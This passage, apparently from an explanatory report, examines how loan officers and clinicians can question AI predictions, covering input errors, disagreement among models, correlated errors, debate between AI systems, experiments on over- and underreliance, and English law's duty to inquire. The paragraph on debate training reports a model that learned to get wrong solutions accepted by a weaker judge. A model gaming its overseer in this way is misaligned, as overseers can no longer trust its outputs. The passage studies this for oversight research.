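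| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for somebody with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The predicted risk is wrong for somebody with similar features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Only the top two levels are reasons to reverse this applicant's refusal. The bottom two are weak signals, since most models make errors somewhere.

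In one example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refused a loan to an applicant who would have got it by asking for 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME also showed that a larger request helped. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should turn a refusal into an approval. Two such similar requests should presumably get the same decision, so one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the refusal.

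They prove with a toy example that this can happen even when the intuition is correct. Suppose each applicant's score x, between 0 and 1, equals their true chance of repayment, and the bank lends when its model estimates this chance to be above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for higher ones, so the bank lends to everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant refused at 0.2 learns that a score just above 0.25 would have been enough. The bank should refuse applicants at both scores, so this applicant has no grounds to challenge the decision. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME would correctly report that a higher score lowers the model's estimate, although it raises the true chance of repayment. But lending is right at 0.6 and at every score within 0.1 of it.

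The argument is less convincing for anchors. Here the intuition is a rule that certain facts are enough for a decision, for example that substantial savings justify a long loan. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the rule doesn't cover the person in question. If a sufficient rule did cover a refused applicant, the refusal would be wrong. But it is hard to know whether a rule is sufficient, because large debts or an unstable job could outweigh the savings.

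Selbst and Barocas were also wary of intuition. People can use it to spot rules that are obviously wrong, but not to settle cases that are merely strange. They cite a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs, which could reflect something real about them or be a coincidence. People also find intuitive explanations too easily. While writing about the classifier that relied on snow, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been just as compelling either way. They recommend asking for records of how people built the model and why they made their choices.

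### Wrong inputs

The simplest reason to reverse a decision is that the model's input was wrong. Suppose the bank finds that the applicant made the "missed" payment on time, but a clerk credited it to another account. M becomes 0, the predicted risk falls to 15%, and the bank approves the loan.

Checking the input data against independent evidence doesn't require understanding the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a bank's decision rule is correct, and an applicant's true features would have received the other decision, then the original decision was wrong. The bank could dispute this only by doubting its own model. Selbst and Barocas similarly noted in 2018 that the one successful challenge using counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues described depended on inaccurate or missing data.

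Errors enter records in ordinary ways. A job changes, a debt appears twice, or a court judgment belongs to somebody with the same name. The officer can look for them as follows:

1. Get the values that the model actually received, since these may differ from the application form.
2. Start with the features that could reverse the decision by themselves. Here those are the missed payment and the debt.
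3. Compare each value with a record closer to the event, such as a bank statement or a payslip, and show the list to the applicant.
4. Correct any errors and run the model again.
5. Find out whether the same fault affected other customers.

The third step needs a source that doesn't depend on the disputed record. A credit agency that copied the missed payment from the bank's file would repeat the bank's mistake.

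### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose instead that the missed payment is real. The bank trains two more models on its past loans, and all three prove equally accurate. For this applicant, they predict risks of 40%, 22% and 19%. Such disagreement between equally good models is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that make the same yes-or-no decisions for everyone but give one person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%.

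*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of how much similarly accurate models disagree. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose decision would change if the institution switched to a single competitor. In an example with 100 people, four models each classify 75 correctly. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same decision from all four, so discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%. On data about criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a model only 1% less accurate than the best gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected 44%.

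Freiesleben and colleagues turn such disagreement into a minimum chance of error. For any applicant, either lending or refusing is correct given the features. If lending is correct, every model that refuses is wrong, and if refusing is correct, every model that lends is wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly is therefore at least

min(share of models that lend, share of models that refuse)

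In the loan case, one of the three models rejects the application, so the estimated share of models that would reject it is one in three. Three models are far too few for a reliable estimate, since the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The bank would need to train dozens, varying only choices it considers arbitrary or equally defensible. It should do this without looking at this applicant's results, or it could keep adding models until it got the answer it wanted.

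The disagreement gives the officer good reason to review the refusal and to stop treating 40% as the only estimate the data support for this applicant. It doesn't show that 22% or 19% is right. Two of the three predictions favor lending, but the average of all three is 27%, which would lead to a refusal. The models may also be equally accurate overall but differ in accuracy for people like this applicant. In the bank's records, about 22% of borrowers with scores near 40% defaulted, which is some evidence for the lower figures.

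Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. That seems too strong for multiplicity alone. When models split between two predictions, the smaller share can't exceed 50%, so it can never show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. If all the models agreed, the smaller share would be zero, but they could still all be wrong.

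### Evidence the model never used

A decision that is right given the model's inputs can still be wrong given everything the decision-maker could know. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history, which were not available to software that scored only the finished essay. They call such facts overruling evidence if including them would change the decision. Their reason for giving this evidence weight is the principle of total evidence, which is that beliefs should be based on all the evidence available.

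Suppose the loan applicant shows savings that would cover a year of repayments. Suppose also that 60% of borrowers who repay have such savings, compared with 20% of those who default. If the predicted 40% risk of default is right, the odds of default are 40 to 60. Such savings are a third as common among defaulters as among those who repay, so the odds fall to 40 to 180, which is a risk of about 18%. The bank should then lend. The two percentages must describe people with the same three features as this applicant. Otherwise the calculation could count the same information twice, since people with high debt probably have less in savings.

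Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that using more evidence does not make decisions wrong more often on average, provided the predictions are as good as the evidence allows. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for this bank's 25%. Suppose 20% of a group would default, so the bank lends to them all. New evidence then splits the group into halves with risks of 10% and 30%, and the bank refuses the 30% half, most of whom would have repaid. Wrong decisions rise from 20% to 40%. Average profit per applicant also rises, from 0.2g to 0.3g, where g is the gain on a good loan, so the extra evidence helps the bank but not necessarily its applicants.

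A bank rarely has a model that includes the new fact an applicant brings, so the applicant has to argue that it matters. Applicants will also select evidence in their own favour, so an officer should ask what a fuller file would show. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the correct decision, and leave open who should supply and judge the evidence when they don't. Like Huang and Grote, they acknowledge costs and a risk to trade secrets, and training extra models would add to the costs. No check could catch some errors, such as refusing an applicant who later wins the lottery and would have repaid.

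### When a second opinion is independent

Asking another model is cheaper than gathering new facts, but Goldman's point about disciples applies to models too. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement adds little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

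where p₁ and p₂ are the models' chances of accepting a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both be wrong 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 2.5%, five times as high.

Language models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on a standard set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if the models were accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that this happened 87% of the time on questions about Colombian law. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

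Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the problem as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise this above 2.6. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

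Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, it lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. They suggest asking both models about a claim and its opposite separately, which can reveal shared errors without known answers. If both models accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error. The test misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

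A useful second opinion for the loan officer draws on different information from the model's and comes from someone who hasn't seen its prediction. Another model trained on the bank's past loans doesn't add different information, and a colleague who already knows about the 40% may be influenced by it. A colleague who interviews the applicant before seeing the score meets both conditions.

### Critics and debates between models

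A second model can also generate arguments against the first model's prediction. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems generate arguments for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The officer would then be in the position of Goldman's novice, who can hear each expert answer the other's objections.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief. In the main test, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single copy argued for one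 statement, true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because a lone adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Readers of a debate still chose the false statement 42% of the time. Combining several people's separate votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the debate as a group added nothing. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

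In earlier experiments, as Carro and colleagues summarise them, debate worked when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, and often failed when they had no such advantage. Two models debating this loan would have the same three facts as the officer, and neither would know whether the applicant will repay, so their debate probably wouldn't help the officer much. A critic with access to the applicant's bank statements could be more useful, because it could point to entries for the officer to check.

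Critics can also mislead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model accepted its solutions. It soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the weaker model's judgments reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to a model trained with the true answers. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was correct. Stronger systems may also be harder to oversee with any of these methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

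### When a check pays for itself

If we ignore false alarms, a check is worth making when

chance of error × share of errors caught × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 60% of such errors, and catching one saves $5,000. The check would save an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $300, so it is worth doing if it costs $80. At that price, it would be worth doing for any chance of error above about 2.7%.

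False alarms reduce the benefit. If the check wrongly overturned 5% of correct predictions, at a loss of $2,000 each, the average loss would be 0.90 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $90. The check would still be worth $130 after subtracting its own cost.

A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. After the first, the chance of an undetected error is 4%. Another $80 check that caught 60% of those errors would be worth $120, again ignoring false alarms. If it caught only 20% of them because it tended to miss the same errors as the first, it would be worth $40, which is less than it costs.

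The bank can estimate the chance of error from its record, and it can estimate the share of errors a check catches by planting known errors in test files. The loss avoided depends on whose losses count. A wrongful refusal costs the bank only the profit on one loan, but the applicant may lose a home or a business, so a bank that counts only its own losses will check too few refusals. A check has no value for the decision if no possible result would change the decision. For example, confirming when this applicant started their job wouldn't help, because the bank would refuse at 35% as well as at 40%.

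## What experiments show about people who question AI advice

The questions in the earlier sections can expose a bad prediction, but they improve decisions only if people use the answers well, which experiments suggest is difficult. An explanation often makes people more likely to follow an AI system's advice, whether or not the advice is right, while experienced professionals often reject good advice.

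### How researchers measure reliance

Suppose the bank tests its loan officers on 100 old files. In 90 of them, the model's advice is right by the bank's own rules. In the other ten, the bank has planted an error, such as an on-time payment recorded as missed, so the model advises refusing a loan that the bank should make. An officer who accepts all the advice gets 90% of the files right without catching a single error. An officer who catches all ten errors but also rejects ten pieces of good advice gets 90% right too, so average accuracy doesn't show which officer caught the errors.

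Researchers therefore score people separately on right and wrong advice. Besides overreliance, they measure underreliance, which means rejecting right advice. For a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

where a is the share of advice that is right, F is the share of right advice the person follows, and R is the share of wrong advice the person overrides. Suppose an explanation makes an officer follow all advice 10 percentage points more often, good or bad. F rises by 10 points and R falls by 10. If the model is right 75% of the time, the officer's accuracy rises by 5 points, even though the officer has become no better at spotting errors. If the model is right only 25% of the time, accuracy falls by 5 points.

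These scores don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because people may have reached the same answer on their own. In most studies, people now give one judgement before seeing the advice and another after. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It gives two further measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

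A study of 223 dermatologists shows how much an average can hide. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked them to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, before and after seeing an AI's rating. The researchers had made the AI wrong on five of the pictures. When a dermatologist's first rating and the AI's advice differed in correctness, the results were:

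| First rating | AI advice | Final rating | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

Relative AI reliance was 139 out of 1,384, or 10%, and relative self-reliance was 487 out of 569, or 86%. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points on the pictures the AI got right and fell by 7 on those it got wrong, for an overall gain of one point, to 65%. Dermatologists who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 79%, so underreliance lowered their accuracy far more than overreliance did. The scoring probably exaggerates this difference, because the researchers counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "benign" to "unsure" about a malignant lesion got no credit.

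Dermatologists who said they trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Asking officers how much they trust a model therefore doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately.

### What explanations added in recent experiments

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) revealed an AI's answer and its explanation one at a time to separate their effects. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They could change their own answer after each step.

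The AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 without improving their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

With 27 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But a second experiment, with 100 students in separate groups, also found no significant benefit from adding an explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities to its answer. Students with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5% of the puzzles, compared with 24.6% for those without it.

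More persuasive writing doesn't help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't change people's accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, while the extremely persuasive version mainly slowed them down.

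Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations together with another way of making AI advice less opaque. They asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 cars, with advice from an AI that was right about 12 of them. Some people saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone. Half of each group got written explanations.

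Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. Average accuracy improved, but the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

The separate verdicts had a similar effect on right advice, which people followed 74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%. But people also overrode wrong advice less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, people's accuracy rises by about 2 percentage points overall. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time, the separate verdicts would make them less accurate.

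The two separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when they agreed. People took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right just as often when its verdicts disagreed. A bank that showed its officers several scores from similar models could expect the same reaction.

Explanations also take time to read. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively. They took about 6 or 7 seconds per item when they saw only the AI's verdict, and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw its written reasoning. The reasoning increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, but did not significantly change accuracy.

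This study also shows why experiments on overreliance need a group without AI. People working alone were wrong on 52% to 54% of the items that the AI got wrong, so only the difference from that rate is an effect of the AI. Tutors were wrong on 66% of these items when they saw the AI's verdict, and on 75% when they also saw its reasoning. For lay people, the figures were 76% and 80%.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

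Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. In the best-known medical demonstration, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

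| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. The effect may differ in size in a clinic, because the system was simulated and was wrong far more often than a real one would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

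Another 2023 study, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model's mistakes. American hospital clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure along with predictions from AI models. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in old patients. The biased predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and images showing that the models relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray didn't significantly reduce the harm.

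AI can mislead doctors by failing to give an alert, as well as by giving a wrong one. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same cases with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its cases included unusually many AI errors, but unlike the mammogram study, it compared the readers with their own unaided work.

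People with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Wrong advice from humans can mislead people too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of judging an adviser.

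Two clinical studies from 2026 examined AI tools that researchers had built for real medical work. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients three times, at least a week apart: alone, with the AI's recommended dose, and with that dose plus an explanation that specialists had helped to refine. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the recommendation, and 0.89 with the explanation added. The last improvement wasn't statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

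The researchers also gave clinicians scrambled explanations that made no medical sense, without telling them. The benefit shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for junior clinicians. A clinician who checked the dose against the explanation should have noticed that something was wrong.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a program that highlights behaviours in a child's records and suggests whether the child has autism. Trainees were right 68.75% of the time when the program was right, and never when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training were right 56.25% of the time when the program was right and 66.67% when it was wrong. But only 21 clinicians took part, and the figures for wrong suggestions are based on about ten decisions, so they are only weak evidence that wrong suggestions mislead trainees.

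Experience can also lead people to reject advice they should have taken. In the study of praise, the tutors were less accurate overall than the lay people (71.2% against 74.7%) because they more often overrode the AI when it was right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A bank that only warned its officers about overreliance could make them reject correct advice more often.

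### The average over hundreds of experiments

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. They expressed differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, people with AI did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

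*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The newest data suggest that the loss persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact figures may change.

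The two analyses seem to conflict on explanations. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no clear difference to whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone. The 2026 analysis found larger improvements over people working alone in studies where the AI gave explanations. Both results would follow if explanations mostly make people agree with the AI more. When the AI is better than the person, more agreement raises the person's accuracy towards the AI's level but not above it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons between studies don't establish causes.

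Their 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. This is also only a correlation, but it fits the earlier finding that people add the most where they are better than the AI.

### When explanations did help

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment had a very different result from their two experiments with visual puzzles. They gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the American law-school entrance test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, 60% of which were right. Students who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, which is better than the AI did alone.

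The next table compares this with the used-car experiment. Each row shows what happened when the researchers added something to the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, correcting wrong advice meant rejecting the AI's answer and also picking the right one.

| What people saw in addition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Used cars: written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
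| Used cars: separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Law-school questions: the AI's explanation | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |
| Law-school questions: an expert's explanation | 62.5% → 68.3% | 27.5% → 36.2% |
| Law-school questions: probabilities | 62.5% → 55.0% | 27.5% → 35.0% |

With the AI's explanations, students followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice, probably because the page contained everything they needed to check each step of the argument. An explanation of a visual puzzle, by contrast, has to be translated back into shapes, and a used-car listing doesn't include the car's fair price. But the experiments also used different AI models, and each group had only 20 students, so Cohen and colleagues can't say which difference mattered. Even the best group corrected no more than half of the AI's errors.

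Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the role of checking more directly in 2023, using mazes. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by it, so overreliance is partly a choice. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking much easier than solving it, but not when checking the explanation took as much work as solving the maze. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results support Fok and Weld's view that an explanation is useful if it lets people verify the answer. They may also explain why people in the fact-checking study still accepted many false verdicts when given evidence boxes, since the documents were easy to open but took effort to read.

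In medicine, AI support has also helped more in some tasks than in others. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In an older trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the results may differ because a radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, while judging a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested this explanation.

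### Making people think first

If people accept AI advice because checking it is tiresome, one remedy is to make accepting it harder, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people disliked the versions that worked best. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the few measures with a positive record. However, Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less even when it was right.

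People who decide before seeing the advice can compare it with their own answer, but they also have an opinion to defend. In Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their own confidence at 1 out of 5, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at 5. That is sensible if confident people tend to be right. The dermatologists also gave their own rating first, and they ignored most of the good advice that followed. Neither study compared people who decided first with people who didn't, so we can't tell how much of this stubbornness came from deciding first.

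Partial explanations are a gentler approach. They give people material to think about without the conclusion. In a 2022 experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, people who saw the AI's explanation without its recommendation learned more about nutrition than people who saw both. The loan officer could see the three inputs and the records behind them before seeing the 40%. But this approach takes time, and it withholds the part of the AI's output that produced nearly all the gains in the puzzle experiments.

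Whether any such measure helps depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a forced pause makes officers override 10 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 5 points more of the right advice. If the model is right 75% of the time, the pause prevents 2.5 errors per 100 decisions and causes 3.75. The bank would still gain if following wrong advice cost it more than 1.5 times as much as rejecting right advice. In the used-car experiment, people overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so encouraging them to override more in general would probably have made them less accurate.

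### Learning from the AI's mistakes

A loan officer who finds out which predictions were wrong might learn when to distrust the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of 74 had told participants the right answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair did slightly better than either alone (0.30), although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no benefit. No study had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

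More recent experiments are less encouraging. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether it was right, and explanations still didn't make them more accurate. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 doctors even simpler feedback, showing them the result after each decision. Each doctor decided whether to give a new drug to 60 invented patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive or hardly sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

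The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled as highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the doctors failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

One reason may be that the doctors treated fewer patients in the second group, so they saw fewer recoveries there, which seemed to confirm the label. Loan officers have a harder task because they may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learn whether a refused applicant would have. They should therefore get feedback from files with known errors, or from a summary of many past loans, rather than rely on their memory of individual cases.

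### A working arrangement for the bank

The evidence favours deciding in advance which cases need a person's judgement, over showing everyone an explanation and hoping that they notice errors. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI's answer had stood whenever its two highest probabilities were far apart, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. They worked this out afterwards from answers the students had already given, so a bank would have to test such a rule on new cases. It could proceed as follows:

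1. Test officers alone, the model alone, and officers with the model on the same files, including some with planted errors. Record how much right advice the officers follow and how much wrong advice they override.
2. Let the model's advice stand where its record is good and the officers add nothing. Send officers the cases where the record is poor, the score is near the threshold, or somebody may know something that the model doesn't.
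3. In those cases, have the officer check the inputs against the original records and write down a provisional decision before seeing the score.
4. Then show the score with its record for similar applicants. Add an explanation only if the officer can check it against the file or by running the model again.
5. Require a specific fact or test result for any override, such as a corrected payment record, instead of a general feeling that the model is wrong.
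6. Report the test results back to the officers, and keep giving them some files without the model.

The last step guards against a loss of skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% during the three months after. Other changes could explain the drop, but a bank that depends on its officers to catch the model's errors should check whether they can still catch them.

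The applicant with the 40% score would go to an officer because, based on the bank's records, scores in this range appear to overstate the risk. The officer would check the missed payment and the debt before seeing the score. If both entries were right, the officer would then see the score beside the record of similar borrowers, and could ask the applicant for more evidence. The officer would read a fluent explanation of the model's prediction last, if at all.

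## What the law requires decision-makers to find out and explain

In some settings, the law requires decision-makers to question a prediction before they act on it, or to explain it afterwards. The duty to inquire concerns whether they have good enough grounds for relying on the prediction, while the duty to explain concerns what the person affected can find out. Meeting one duty doesn't mean meeting the other. For example, a bank officer who has never seen the model's record can still tell an applicant exactly which inputs it used, and one who has tested the model thoroughly can still send out a refusal without reasons.

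### The duty to inquire in English law

In English public law, the duty to inquire comes from a dispute about grammar schools. A newly elected council in Tameside dropped a plan to replace its selective schools, which left it little time to choose pupils for the coming year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, so the Secretary of State decided that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the plan. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) recounts that the minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without their cooperation. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

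This duty is not very demanding. The High Court's *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, summarises the principles from earlier judgments. The public body decides what to look into and how far to go. A court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the necessary information (the *Wednesbury* standard, named after an older case), not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. The judges held, for example, that the ministry didn't have to consult relatives or the public before it licensed the dig, because at that point the bones were unlikely to be the king's.

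### Inquiring into the AI system as well as the case

Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences an official's decision, the official should inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. The official should find out whether the tool addresses the question to be decided under the statute, how often it is wrong, and for whom. How far the official must pursue these questions depends on the statute and on how heavily the decision relies on the tool.

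His example is homelessness. Whether an English council must house a homeless person can depend on whether that person is "vulnerable". The Supreme Court took this to mean "significantly more vulnerable than ordinarily vulnerable" as a result of being homeless, in a 2015 judgment quoted in Cornerstone Barristers' *10 years on Nzolameso and Hotak* (2025). Cornerstone Barristers add that being vulnerable is not the same as being disabled, and that the person's characteristics must be linked to the effect homelessness has on them.

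Suppose a council buys a tool that predicts whether an applicant has a disability. Even if it were always right, it wouldn't show whether the applicant is vulnerable under the statute, because two people with the same disability may cope very differently without a home. The tool would have the same fault as the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. An official who treated its score as a finding of vulnerability would have asked the wrong question.

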